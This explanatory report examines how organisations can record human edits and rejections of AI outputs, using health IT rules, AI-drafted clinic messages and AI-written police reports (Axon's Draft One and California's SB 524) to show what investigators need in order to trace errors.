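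The final HTI-5 rule was published on 28 October 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The rule takes effect on 28 December, except for some provisions that start on 1 January 2027.

The final version is much narrower than the proposal. It removes 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. Pennic reports that the office, now called ONC, preserved "foundational privacy and security requirements". Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, says that ONC kept all of these requirements. If so, all three audit criteria remain, along with the one on patients' amendments.

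It is less clear whose objections led the office to change its plans. The EHR Association (2026), which represents health record developers, welcomed the office's decision not to finalise some proposals that the association had raised concerns about. It did not name those proposals, so its statement doesn't show that developers had asked to keep the audit criteria.

The feedback requirement very probably survives too. ASTP/ONC had proposed only to renumber it, and the removals Pennic describes are from other paragraphs of the decision support rule. An American agency also can't normally delete a requirement it had proposed to keep, because the public would have had no chance to comment on the deletion. ASTP/ONC does not appear to have extended the requirement to predictive tools, and it had not proposed to do so.

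### AI-drafted messages and visit notes

The feedback requirement does not cover AI drafts of messages and notes. A language model learns from training data, so its draft is not an evidence-based intervention, and a tool that only writes up a visit may not count as decision support. Whether a hospital keeps the first draft therefore depends on the product, its settings and the hospital's policy. Keeping drafts is feasible, since the data for a study of Stanford's drafted replies included the text of both used and discarded drafts.

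In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors sent some erroneous AI drafts to patients without editing them. Unlike researchers running a simulation, who can know in advance which drafts are wrong, a clinic may find out only after a patient is harmed.

Visit notes add another step because the AI works from speech. It drafts a note from the doctor's conversation with the patient, and the doctor corrects and signs it. If a patient takes 15 milligrams of a drug but the signed note says 50, the error could have entered at several points.

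| Recording of the visit | AI's first draft | Signed note | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Fifteen" | 50 mg | 50 mg | The software made the error and the doctor did not correct it |
| "Fifteen" | 15 mg | 50 mg | Someone introduced the error while editing |
| "Fifty" | 50 mg | 50 mg | Someone said the wrong number and the software copied it |

With only the signed note, an investigator could not tell whether the software misheard, someone misspoke, or the error was introduced in editing. If the hospital deletes the recording but keeps the first draft, the investigator can identify an editing error but can't distinguish between the other two causes. They need different remedies, because a developer can fix software that confuses "fifteen" with "fifty", while a wrong number spoken in the room calls for a check against the prescription. Hospitals have a good reason to delete recordings,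 however, since these may contain private remarks that no doctor would put in a note.

What the hospital records also depends on where the doctor edits the draft. If the doctor works in the AI company's app and transfers the finished note to the health record, the hospital's audit trail may contain only one entry, for the note's arrival. The draft and corrections would then exist only in the company's system, if the company kept them. Even a hospital that preserves its audit trail could lose this evidence when the company deletes its copy.

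### Combining the records with interviews

Override records help investigators decide whom to interview and what to ask. In a case like the Mayo Clinic's isolation alert, investigators could sort the records by location and user, two of the fields in the American feedback rule, to find where overrides were concentrated. They would still need interviews to learn why clinicians overrode the alert, unless the clinicians had typed a reason.

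Before relying on a sequence of events drawn from several systems, an investigator needs to check that their clocks agree. If the AI tool's clock runs 20 seconds ahead of the health record's, a reply can appear to have gone out before the draft existed. Certified software that lets patients view or send their own records keeps a log of those actions. In HTI-5, ASTP/ONC proposed to stop requiring this software to synchronise its clock by a standard method. Developers had argued that the operating system should handle synchronisation, and ASTP/ONC expected them to keep synchronising clocks without the requirement.

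At the invented clinic, it would make sense for the investigator to ask the nurse to describe handling messages on an ordinary morning before showing the nurse the log. Someone who has just read "opened 10:14:05, sent 10:14:16" may explain the 11 seconds instead of describing how they normally work. The investigator could then show the nurse the stored draft, in the same screen layout if possible, and ask which parts the clinic expected nurses to check. The manager should answer that question separately, because the manager and the nurse may have understood the nurse's job differently.

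The nurse might say, "I checked the medication list", when the audit trail has no entry for opening it. The nurse could still be right, because the list might have appeared beside the draft without a click, or the software might not log that view. The investigator can find out by opening a test message and looking at what the trail records. If opening the list always creates an entry, the nurse's memory is probably mistaken, perhaps because the nurse usually did check the list. If the list was on the screen all along, the log can't show whether the nurse read it. The investigator would then need to ask why a list that contradicted the draft was so easy to miss, and watch other nurses answer messages on the same screen.

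## What to record for each edit or rejection

The nurse's 11 seconds are hard to interpret mainly because the clinic recorded so little else about the decision. A fuller record has 12 fields, each of which an investigator needs to answer a particular question.

| Field | What to store | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Output as shown | The full text, alert or proposed action, as the reviewer first saw it | Who wrote the faulty line, the AI or a person? |
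| System | Versions of the model and its prompt (its written instructions), and the data it looked up | Where did the fault start, and could it happen again? |
| Rest of the screen | Warnings, scores and source documents, and which panels were open | Could the reviewer have seen that the output was wrong? |
| Reviewer | A named person and that person's role at the time | Whom should investigators interview? |
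| Authority | What this person could change, refuse or pass on | Was the reviewer allowed to stop it? |
| Times | When the output appeared and when the reviewer decided | Was there time to check? |
| Decision type | Acceptance, edit, rejection, override, referral to someone else, or no response | Did the reviewer agree, or never respond? |
| Exact change | The text before and after | Which words did the reviewer leave alone? |
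| Reason | A code, a comment or both | Did the reviewer spot this fault or object to something else? |
| Point of no return | When the action took effect, and any way to undo it | Could anyone still have stopped the harm? |
| What happened next | Later corrections, complaints and outcomes | Did this decision lead to the harm? |
| Who was told | The recipient, the time and any reply | Who knew about the fault before the incident? |

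Software can fill in most of this from the login, the access permissions and the events on the screen. Only the reason has to come from the reviewer. The last two fields stay open after the decision, so people must be able to add to the record later without changing what it already contains.

### Fields that are easy to get wrong

The record for each edit or rejection needs both the model requested and the model that answered, because the two can differ. Many companies send their AI requests through a gateway, software that chooses a model for each request. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) compared two logs of the same 60 requests from a coding assistant. The assistant's log listed claude-sonnet-4-6 every time, but the gateway's log listed MiniMax-M2.7, the model the gateway had actually used. An investigator with only the assistant's log would test the wrong model.

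What the screen shows can also differ from the underlying data. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes a detailed record for people who check AI-generated labels on industrial data. In its example, AI agents argue over what a temperature sensor in a fictional air-conditioning system measures. The two leading answers are almost tied, at 0.045 and 0.044, but the software displays them rescaled to 1.00 and 0.99. A reviewer could easily take 1.00 to mean near certainty. An investigator who had only the underlying scores would wonder why the reviewer had ignored the near tie.

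Logs often identify an organisation instead of a person. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging for its AI product and could then trace errors that customers reported. The logs identified the customer organisation but not the person who had checked the output. Fixing this would mean changing how users log in, and could conflict with data privacy. *Agentic process evidence*, which proposes a signed record for AI-written code, requires the name of an accountable owner but makes the reviewer's name optional. Its sample record has the same email address in both fields, so an investigator would know who was responsible but not whether a second person had reviewed the code.

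The record needs more than two options for what the person decided. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes a format that hospital software can use to report what a clinician did with a piece of advice. *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model*, part of a draft of the next version, allows only two outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden". A doctor who takes a suggested prescription but halves the dose has to be recorded as one or the other. In an air traffic control example, Gaube and colleagues list other things a controller can do with a recommendation, including asking a pilot or supervisor to verify it, switching off the AI function for a while, and escalating to technical support. A controller who asks a pilot to check has not yet accepted or rejected the recommendation, so if the record forces a choice at that point, investigators will later see a decision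 that nobody had made.

The safest way to record the exact change is to keep the complete text from before and after the edit. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* reports that clinicians correct medication doses, names and test details in AI-drafted notes, but also turn paragraphs into lists and move whole passages under other headings. Software that marks changes may show a moved paragraph as one long deletion and one long insertion, which makes a corrected dose inside it hard to spot. An investigator who has both texts can compare them again with a better method. Intermediate versions matter too. Akhtar and Freeman acknowledge that their demonstration software overwrites an argument when a reviewer edits it a second time, which loses the result of the first edit.

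### Was a human able to intervene?

The fields that ordinary logs most often lack are those for authority, times and the point of no return. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) describes a log that shows that an AI system sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who could retract it. These facts are also hard to recover later. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a June 2026 discussion on a European Commission website, contributor Royce Priem pointed out that what a clinician saw, and whether the clinician could still step in, exist only at the moment of the decision. If they are not recorded then, later paperwork cannot recover them.

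Janssen turns this problem into a general criterion, under which a record answers a question if some procedure can reliably work out the true answer from the record alone. The criterion covers yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether protected data left a controlled system, but not broader questions, such as whether a system is fair.

A log that records only when a draft was opened and sent doesn't show what the user was allowed to change. Suppose nurses at two clinics each open a draft at 10:14:05 and send it at 10:14:16. One is allowed to rewrite anything in the draft, while the other can correct only dates. Their log entries would be identical, so an investigator couldn't tell from them which nurse could have changed the tablet advice.

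Janssen concludes that a record has to do two things. It must classify the events in terms that matter to the question, which Janssen calls typing, and it must state the relation between them on which the answer depends. For "was a human able to intervene?", the answer depends on whether someone had the authority to stop the action, and a usable period in which to do it, at the point of decision. Applied to the nurse's message, the record builds up like this:

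| What the record contains | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| Draft opened at 10:14:05, message sent at 10:14:16 | Someone sent a message |
| The same, with the user classified as a reviewer who can stop messages, and sending classified as final | The clinic had given someone the power to stop messages |
| The same, with the nurse's power linked to this draft and in force from 10:14:05 until sending | This nurse could have stopped this message during those 11 seconds |

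Many records would get an investigator only as far as the middle row. The nurse might have had the right role but no access to this patient's messages, or the software might have sent the draft by itself before the nurse touched it. Lists of roles and events would look the same in either case. The relation between user and draft is not enough by itself either, because a record could link the two for 11 seconds without showing whether the user was allowed to refuse the draft or only to read it.

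Janssen restricts the criterion to findings of fact, yet deciding whether a period was "usable" is partly a judgement. A record can hold the length of the period, but someone still has to decide whether it was long enough. Eleven seconds is plenty of time to press "discard" and may be too little to check a medication list. The practical answer is for the software to store the times and leave that judgement to investigators, instead of writing "intervention possible: yes".

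Janssen says the criterion is necessary but not sufficient. A record that meets it can be incomplete, selective or false, and the person with the authority can still be incompetent or too slow. The clinic's software might mark every user as able to refuse every draft because that was the default setting, and an investigator who relied on the record would get the wrong answer. Copying the authority field from the permissions that the software enforces would help, though a manager may have told staff never to use a permission they had. Digital signatures don't solve this because, as *Agentic process evidence* notes, a valid signature does not prove that the signed statements are true or that nothing is missing.

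The case for the criterion so far rests on argument. Janssen has designed an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. One panel would get a plain log, another would get the log and the links between events, and a third would get the log, the links and the classifications. Panellists could also answer that they cannot tell. If the panel with the plain log did as well as the panel with everything on questions that depend on the links, the criterion would be false or trivial. The July 2026 report contains no results, and Janssen does not appear to have published any since. The example of the two nurses shows that some records cannot settle the question, but it doesn't show how often real investigators get stuck for this reason, since they can also interview people and read the clinic's rules.

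### Recording a sequence of steps

A single decision record has one reviewer and one decision. Real work often doesn't fit that format, and two proposals from 2026 are meant to capture more of it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from confusion between people and AI about who is doing what, and that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss this. Besides the points at which someone was supposed to check the work, it would record:

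- transfers of authority between people and the system
- the system's declared role and the role it plays in practice
- "repair episodes", in which someone notices a misunderstanding and fixes it
- "grounding signals", which indicate whether the person and the system understand the task in the same way
- who owned the final decision

Much of this overlaps with the 12 fields, but the comparison of declared and actual roles adds something that no single decision record could supply. One of the paper's examples is an invented hiring process. If a company says its AI only advises recruiters, but the recruiters never open an application that the AI ranked below 20th, the AI is in effect rejecting people. Each recruiter's record could look normal. The pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of records, including those for applications that nobody opened.

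The paper's other example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. No employee reviewed the chatbot's answer before the passenger read it, so there was no reviewer's decision to record. An empty field for who owned the final decision would have shown the airline, before any dispute, that nobody was checking.

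In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) propose recording, as it happens, how much of a task a person hands over to an AI, what checking they do afterwards, and whether they take back control. They would interpret this trace alongside time pressure, how competent the person thought the AI was, and what was at stake. For example, if someone asked an AI to put the events of a video in order, checked one segment, accepted part of the answer and then took over after noticing a mistake, a final label of "verified" would omit nearly all of that.

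In their own experiment, 56 students and researchers, mostly in computing, judged an AI's answers to questions about videos and then chose how they would use it for a similar task. In 230 of 392 trials they chose "use with verification", which could mean anything from glancing at the video to working out the answer independently. They also chose to keep some control in 79% of the trials where they rated their trust as high, so a record that a reviewer trusted the system would be a poor substitute for a record of what the reviewer checked.

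In one experiment, the odds that a participant would choose a more hands-off option rose by about a fifth with each successive task. The experiment cannot separate tiredness from growing familiarity, and participants were stating intentions about a future task. Still, an investigator would want to know how many drafts a reviewer had already handled that morning, which can be worked out from ordinary timestamps.

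Nobody has yet built or tested the full delegation trace. For incident records, its sequence of events looks more useful than its measures of context, because software can log that the nurse opened a draft, changed a date, undid the change and made it again. It can't observe how competent the nurse thought the AI was, and asking during a busy clinic would interrupt the work being recorded.

### Rejections that leave no record

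People often decline AI output without pressing a "reject" button. They ignore a suggestion, ask for new versions until they get one they like, or close the draft and write their own. An organisation that counts only button presses will miss all of these.

HL7's format has one such gap by design. If a clinician does nothing with a piece of advice, the hospital's software sends no feedback to the service that produced it, partly because the clinician may still act on the advice later. That is a sensible reason not to record a rejection, but it means the service's feedback data are the same whether 500 doctors scrolled past a warning or nobody received it.

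Writing from scratch can be more common than editing. In the Dutch hospital trial described in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians began 390 of the 919 replies from a blank page. Together with the replies that kept little of the AI's draft, these make up about three quarters of the total. Some clinicians who started from a blank page may have read the draft and found it wrong, while others may never have looked at it. To distinguish these cases, the software has to record whether the draft was on screen and for how long. It should also link the clinician's reply to the unused draft, so investigators can see whether the clinician contradicted the draft or gave the same information in a warmer tone.

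Repeated regeneration deserves more suspicion than it gets. Suppose a doctor asks an AI to summarize a patient's scan report, presses "try again" four times and files the fifth version. If the software keeps only that version, the doctor appears to have accepted the first draft. The doctor might have been careful, rejecting four versions with obvious errors, or might equally have been avoiding a finding that those versions mentioned and the fifth left out. An investigator can tell which only if the software keeps every version, numbers them and stores each press of the button as a rejection.

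The hardest cases to record are those in which the user doesn't respond. Hou and colleagues, who study AI coding tools, observe that software cannot distinguish an abandoned session from one that has yet to produce a result. Designers can set a time limit or have the system signal that work has ended. Both are better than guessing, but when a time limit expires, the entry should be "no response", never "rejected". The coding plug-in that records a refusal after ten seconds makes this mistake. A clinic could close each unanswered draft at the end of the shift and reopen the record if somebody used the draft the next day.

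### How much to ask of the reviewer

The reason for an edit or rejection is the most valuable field, but it also takes the most time for a busy person to provide. Codes from a list are quick to choose and easy to count, but the list may not include the reason a person wants to give. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times and doctors overrode it 742 times, each time choosing one reason from a list. The choices were repeating the measurement, ordering a different dose, discussing it with the patient, reviewing the chart, or "other".

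All of those except "other" are plans for what to do next, so a doctor who thought the recommendation was wrong had no code for it. The codes alone suggest that doctors mostly meant to look into the matter. The 98 comments that doctors typed were more revealing. Some disagreed with the recommendation, while others wrote that the patient could not tolerate the drug, that another doctor should decide, or that the alert disrupted their work.

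A better list would have a code for "this is wrong", separate from "correct but not useful" and "not my decision". Choosing "wrong" could open a box for a short comment, ideally with a link to the evidence. Akhtar and Freeman's sample record is a good example. In it, an AI agent attributes a breakdown to a faulty sensor and cites a service bulletin. The reviewer rejects the argument with the reason "B1 excludes serial suffix 2407", meaning that the bulletin does not apply to this unit. An investigator could check that claim quickly, even years later, without finding the reviewer. The rejected argument also stays in the record, so the investigator can see what the reason refers to.

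Asking for reasons only when people reject an output leaves out most of the outputs that cause harm, because somebody accepted those. HL7's format has a field for the reason behind an override but none for the reason behind an acceptance. Akhtar and Freeman's record has fields for both, but the reviewer in their example writes that the chosen label "matches reviewed evidence", which would fit any approval. If the nurse had to type a reason for every draft, the clinic would soon have thousands of entries reading "looks fine", which would make careless approvals look considered. It is more informative to store whether the nurse opened the medication list, and to ask for a written reason only in a small random sample of acceptances.

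Asking for a reason only when staff reject a draft may not save much time either. At the discard rate in Stanford's clinics, a clinic with 200 drafts a day would discard about 183, and spending ten seconds on a reason for each would take staff half an hour a day. Putting a "discard as unsafe" button next to the plain "discard" button would save most of that time. Some people in a hurry will press the plain button for an unsafe draft, so the clinic should also read a sample of the ordinary discards.

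Organisations also have to decide whether to keep a record for every output or only for risky ones. *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that keeping everything can expose workers' actions and private data to people who don't need them. But the Lion Air investigators could interpret unusual events because the recorder had also stored the ordinary ones. Akhtar and Freeman suggest a compromise. In their example, 18 of 247 sensor labels are ambiguous and get a full set of AI arguments to review, while the other 229 get a shorter review. Every label still gets a human decision and a record. Each record includes the threshold that separates the two groups, and that threshold has a named owner.

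This approach is sound for decision records generally, but it uses a model's confidence to decide which outputs get a full record, so a fluent, confident error would get a short one. It would be safer to choose by the consequences of a mistake, so that any draft that mentions medication gets a full record, and to add a random selection of the rest. Fields that take little space, such as the texts, times and names, can be recorded for every draft. Images of the whole screen can be reserved for the riskier group, because they take up more space and capture more private information.

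This works only if reviewers don't feel that the record is there to catch them out. Hou and colleagues recommend explicitly banning the use of their logs to rank individual workers, and reporting only on groups above a minimum size. The clinic needs names in its incident records, but it can keep them out of routine reports. If nurses expect a manager to compare how long they spend on each draft, some will leave drafts open longer to look careful, and the timings will become useless to investigators. Akhtar and Freeman have not measured how much work their scheme adds for reviewers, or whether it improves decisions.

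### The clinic's two records

Here are the records the invented clinic could have had, with some details filled in. The tablet is naproxen, a painkiller that two patients' doctors had told them to stop taking.

| Field | Colleague's rejection, 12 May | Nurse's edit, 26 May | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output as shown | "Please keep taking your naproxen." | "Please keep taking your naproxen. Your blood test is on 2 June." | The AI wrote the harmful advice both times |
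| System | Model 4.1, prompt 12; used a medication list copied on 1 May | Model 4.1, prompt 12; used a medication list copied on 1 May | Both drafts relied on old data |
| Rest of the screen | Current medication list open: naproxen stopped on 6 May | Current medication list closed; it would have shown naproxen stopped on 19 May | The colleague could see the contradiction, but the nurse had to open a panel |
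| Reviewer | Named senior nurse | Named nurse, on the morning message rota | Investigators know whom to interview |
| Authority | Could change or discard any draft | Could correct dates and names, or pass a draft to a doctor | The nurse could not rewrite the advice but could have held the message back |
| Times | Shown 09:40:10, discarded 09:41:02 | Shown 10:14:05, sent 10:14:16 | The colleague took 52 seconds and the nurse 11 |
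| Decision type | Override: discarded the draft and wrote a new reply | Edit | Neither accepted the draft as it stood |
| Exact change | Replaced the whole text; both versions kept | "2 June" became "9 June" | The nurse left the tablet line alone |
| Reason | "Wrong. She stopped this on 6 May." | "Wrong date" | Only the colleague gave the medication error as a reason |
| Point of no return | 09:44:30, when the new reply went out | 10:14:16; the clinic cannot recall a message | Nobody could withdraw the nurse's message |
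| What happened next | The patient received correct advice | The patient took the tablets and went into hospital on 1 June | The first event was a near miss and the second an incident |
| Who was told | Nobody; the screen had no way to report a fault | Nobody, until the hospital phoned on 2 June | The clinic's managers had no warning from the colleague |

The copying date in the system field is the most important detail in these two records. On 12 May, an 11-day-old list might have looked like a brief delay. But a draft two weeks later also used a list copied on 1 May, so the clinic's system had probably stopped copying medication lists to the AI that day. Every draft since then that mentioned medication is now suspect, and an investigator can use the date to find them.

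The records also show that the colleague was better placed than the nurse to catch and fix a problem. The colleague had the current list open and the authority to rewrite the reply, while the nurse had neither and would have had to notice a problem in a line that the clinic did not let nurses change. Comparing only their times would leave this out and make the nurse seem careless. The nurse could still have passed the draft to a doctor, so an investigator would need to find out how long doctors took to answer such referrals and whether the clinic discouraged nurses from making them.

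No field can show whether the nurse read the tablet line. The nurse could have given the reason "wrong date" after reading the whole message and seeing nothing else wrong, or after looking only at the date. The colleague's reason leaves much less doubt because it names the error and gives a date that anyone could have checked. If the software had sent that reason to the person responsible for the AI system on 12 May, the clinic would have had two weeks to find the stalled copy before the nurse opened the second draft.

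## Keeping the AI's first draft: police reports

The clinic's records begin with the AI output as the reviewer saw it. Since 1 January 2026, California has required police to keep something very similar, the AI's first draft of an official report. This was a problem for Draft One, a popular program that drafts police reports from body-camera audio. Its maker, Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police, had deliberately designed it not to keep drafts.

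### How Draft One writes a report

When an officer stops recording, the body camera's audio uploads automatically and Axon's software transcribes it. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the next steps. The officer chooses the recordings, enters the type of incident, the level of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software suggests details that the transcript may lack. The officer can type or speak notes in response, and the AI works these into the text. If the agency allows it, an officer can have the AI write from notes alone.

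The officer then sees a preview, and can ask for a shorter or longer version, add details, discard the draft, or insert it into the report and edit it there. Bracketed placeholders mark facts missing from the audio. Before copying or submitting the text, the officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report in detail and are willing to testify to its accuracy.

Agencies can turn on two features that check whether officers are reading the drafts. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels", and blocks submission until the officer deletes them. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Moving words counts as changing them, so an officer could meet the requirement by reordering sentences without changing any of the AI's claims.

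Real errors can be just as absurd. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) recounts a case in Heber City, Utah, where a body camera picked up a Disney film on a television and the AI-generated report described the officer turning into a frog. That error is easy to catch, but even experienced reviewers struggle to recognize more ordinary AI text. The article also describes a May 2026 study by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, in which 92 supervisors assessed 80 police reports without knowing that Draft One had helped write 20 of them. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports as less accurate, but identified them no better than chance.

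### What disappeared when the officer closed the tab

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, published an investigation based on police records and Axon's manuals. It found that Draft One kept neither the first draft nor the officer's edits. Officers who used another company's records system copied the text into that system, and the draft disappeared when they closed the browser tab. The log showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words the AI had written.

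EFF gave the example of someone who says "yeah" just to show that they are listening. If the report presented this as a confession, nobody could tell from the records whether the AI or the officer was responsible.

At a public discussion of Draft One, an Axon manager said the company did not store the original draft "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee argued that an officer using a word processor wouldn't have to save every draft either. EFF answered that a word processor holds one person's writing, whereas a Draft One report has two sources, Axon and the officer. EFF is right about the first draft, but the comparison is fairer for the later stages, when the officer is revising alone.

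In a written reply to questions about Draft One, Axon pointed to "safeguards to make its use visible at every stage". But knowing that an officer used Draft One doesn't reveal which sentences the AI wrote. Even finding the reports written with it could be difficult. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not list theirs, while the sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 because each carried a searchable disclosure. Axon's 2026 guide describes a report that lists Draft One use across an agency, which should make these reports easier to find.

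Comparing drafts with finished reports was evidently possible. Axon's *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025), dated two weeks before EFF's investigation, explains how a language model would do this for participating agencies. Axon would keep summaries of the edits for up to seven years to help it improve the product. But the process removes personal details, and the sample summary reads "Addition of evidence and chain of custody to document weapon." Axon could learn from such summaries that officers often have to add evidence, but a lawyer or investigator could not use them to find out what an officer changed in a particular report.

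### What California's law requires

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025. The enacted text, *Penal Code section 13663*, is considerably narrower than *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) as its sponsor introduced it that February.

| Subject | Bill as introduced | Law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts to keep | All drafts before the final report | The first draft |
| Edits to keep | All changes by the person preparing the report | None |
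| Audit trail must identify | Who used the AI, who changed the report, and the video used | Who used the AI, and any video and audio used |
| How long | As long as the final report | As long as the official report |
| Disclosure | The AI program and a fixed statement on each page | The same, on each page or in the body of the report |
| Officer's signature | Not mentioned | Must verify that the officer reviewed the report and its facts are true |
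| Legal status of drafts | Not mentioned | A draft is not an officer's statement |

SB 524 requires agencies to keep "the first draft created", which it defines as "the initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence". AW Attorneys' *SB 524*, a law firm's summary, mentions only the initial draft. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025), another firm's update for public agencies, goes further than the statute and tells them to keep all drafts and a record of who made edits. An agency that followed LCW's advice would only keep more than it had to, but an investigator who relied on it might look for edits that nobody had stored and wrongly suspect that someone had deleted them.

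The law also doesn't require agencies to keep the officer's notes, and Draft One doesn't store them. The log shows only that the officer supplied some. If the first draft contains the sentence "He smelled of alcohol", investigators may be unable to tell whether the AI made it up or copied it from the notes. When an officer skips the recordings, the notes are the AI's main source for the account, so nobody can later check whether the AI distorted them.

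The law probably doesn't cover rejected drafts. The duty applies when someone uses AI "to create an official report", so an officer who discards a bad draft and writes the report unaided may leave nothing that the agency has to keep. Draft One includes an optional survey on why the officer discarded the draft, which helps Axon improve the product. Like the clinic colleague's rejection, the officer's answer could be a useful warning, but the guide doesn't describe any way for it to reach the officer's own department.

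### What changed in 2026

When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply with it. Axon responded with a feature that keeps the original draft. The May 2026 edition of its guide still describes the feature as one Axon "will release" in December 2025, so the guide is poor evidence of when agencies got it.

Draft One's feature for saving drafts is off by default. Axon says this avoids storing drafts before an agency has updated its policies. A California department that uses Draft One must therefore turn the feature on or save the drafts some other way. Another optional setting deletes each draft when the footage it was based on is deleted. This would break California's rule if a department keeps reports longer than footage, so Axon advises such agencies to leave the setting off. If an agency blacks out part of a narrative while partially sealing a case, the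 software deletes the original drafts. It logs deletions, so an investigator could still learn that a draft once existed.

The stored draft also differs slightly from the text that the officer edits. Draft One adds the planted errors after the preview, and the stored copy leaves them out, so an investigator can't use that copy to check which absurd sentences the officer had to find.

There is less evidence about whether departments comply. *Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a newsletter from the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, correctly told staff to keep the first AI draft and promised further policy. This shows that the department knew the rule, but doesn't establish whether it followed it. Outsiders will find it hard to check compliance because California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, as EFF notes in its guide to requesting these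 records.

Other states require less. EFF counts California and Utah as the two states that passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025. Utah's law requires a disclaimer and the author's certification that they checked the report, but it doesn't require keeping the draft. The *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a bill that a Utah senator introduced in January 2026, would make agencies publish whether they use settings such as those that plant errors in drafts or require a minimum amount of editing. An investigator could then find out which checks a department had switched on, but not how an officer responded to them. Wyoming didn't specifically require disclosure or draft retention in August 2026, according to reporting cited by SmarterArticles, although three of its police departments were testing AI for reports or evidence.

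Jones (2026), in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports*, found that a small but growing number of Michigan police departments were using AI to write reports, though the Wayne County prosecutor urged caution. By 2025, prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, were refusing to accept any narrative written with AI. The promised time savings are uncertain. Fradella and White (2026), in *AI is writing police reports*, report that studies found none, and that errors can get through even when officers review the drafts.

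### Four ways to store the changes

In an invented case, an officer questions a man called Cole about a stolen bike, and software drafts the report. The software has a "Shorter" button, as Draft One does.

| Time | What happens | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | The AI writes a draft | "I stopped Cole near the station. He said 'yeah' when I asked if he took the bike. He walked away." |
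| 21:01 | The officer presses "Shorter" and the AI writes a new draft | "I stopped Cole near the station. He admitted taking the bike. He walked away." |
| 21:03 | The officer inserts the new draft, changes "admitted" to "denied", then retypes "admitted" | No change |
| 21:05 | The officer signs and saves the report | No change |
| 21:40 | A sergeant changes "walked" to "ran" and saves it | "I stopped Cole near the station. He admitted taking the bike. He ran away." |

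Cole later says that he never confessed and never ran. What an investigator can find out depends on how the software stored the changes. It could keep:

- the AI's first draft and the final report
- every AI draft, and the report each time someone saves it, with names and times
- the inserted draft and a list of differences, with a name and time for each, like tracked changes in a word processor
- every key that anyone presses while editing, with names and times

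| Method | Who turned "yeah" into an admission? | Who made Cole run? | Did the officer try "denied"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and final versions | The officer, apparently | The officer, apparently | No trace |
| Every saved version | The AI | The sergeant, after the officer signed | No trace |
| List of differences | The AI, but the "yeah" is missing | The sergeant, after the officer signed | No trace |
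| Keystroke record | The officer, apparently | The sergeant, after the officer signed | Yes |

The AI wrote "admitted" when the officer asked for a shorter draft, and the sergeant wrote "ran". If only the first and final versions are kept, which is close to California's minimum, it looks as though the officer invented both the confession and the running. The officer still bears some responsibility, having seen the more careful wording a minute earlier and signed the other.

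Axon's guide does not make clear which draft its feature would keep in a case like this. It describes the stored draft both as the "initial version" and as the one the officer reviews before inserting it, but these are different texts once the officer has pressed "Shorter". California's definition points to the 21:00 draft, but an investigator needs both drafts.

The order of the changes matters because it shows which version the officer signed. The officer verified a report in which Cole walked away. If the sergeant's version replaced it without a new signature, the officer appears to have vouched for something they never wrote or approved. Saved versions reveal this, as does a list of differences with a time for each entry. The enacted law requires neither. It also doesn't require a record of who edited the report, though the bill as introduced did, and that record would have identified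 the sergeant.

A list of differences takes up little space and is easy to read, but it is useless without the original text. An agency that already keeps complete versions needs the list only for its names and times, but those are a good reason to store it.

The keystroke record is the most detailed, but it is misleading about the confession. The AI's "admitted" involved no typing, so the record contains only the officer's retyped copy. Storing the inserted draft alongside the keystrokes would fix that, but the record would still miss anything the officer dictated, which Draft One allows. The typed "denied" is also hard to interpret. The officer might have been unsure what Cole meant, or might have started correcting the wrong sentence. A defence lawyer would certainly ask about it, but the officer might not remember, and recording every hesitation is a lot of surveillance for such ambiguous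 evidence.

Saved versions are the best choice for most agencies if the software keeps every AI draft it shows and saves the report whenever someone signs it or passes it on. For Cole's report, this means storing four short texts with names and times.

### Objections to keeping drafts

Storage is the weakest objection to keeping drafts. An 800-word draft takes up about 5 kilobytes as plain text, so 100,000 of them would need about half a gigabyte, far less than the body-camera video departments already store. Deciding who may see the drafts and when to delete them will cost more than the disk space.

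Axon's "disclosure headaches" are a more serious concern. A defence lawyer who has the first draft can ask why the officer corrected one sentence and left another alone. Some officers may respond by editing as little as possible, although a lawyer can just as easily ask why they left a false sentence in. But discarding drafts doesn't reliably protect officers, because an honest officer then can't prove that the AI was at fault. In Cole's case, the officer would need the 21:01 draft to show where "admitted" came from. EFF also warns that without drafts, a dishonest officer can blame the AI for a false statement.

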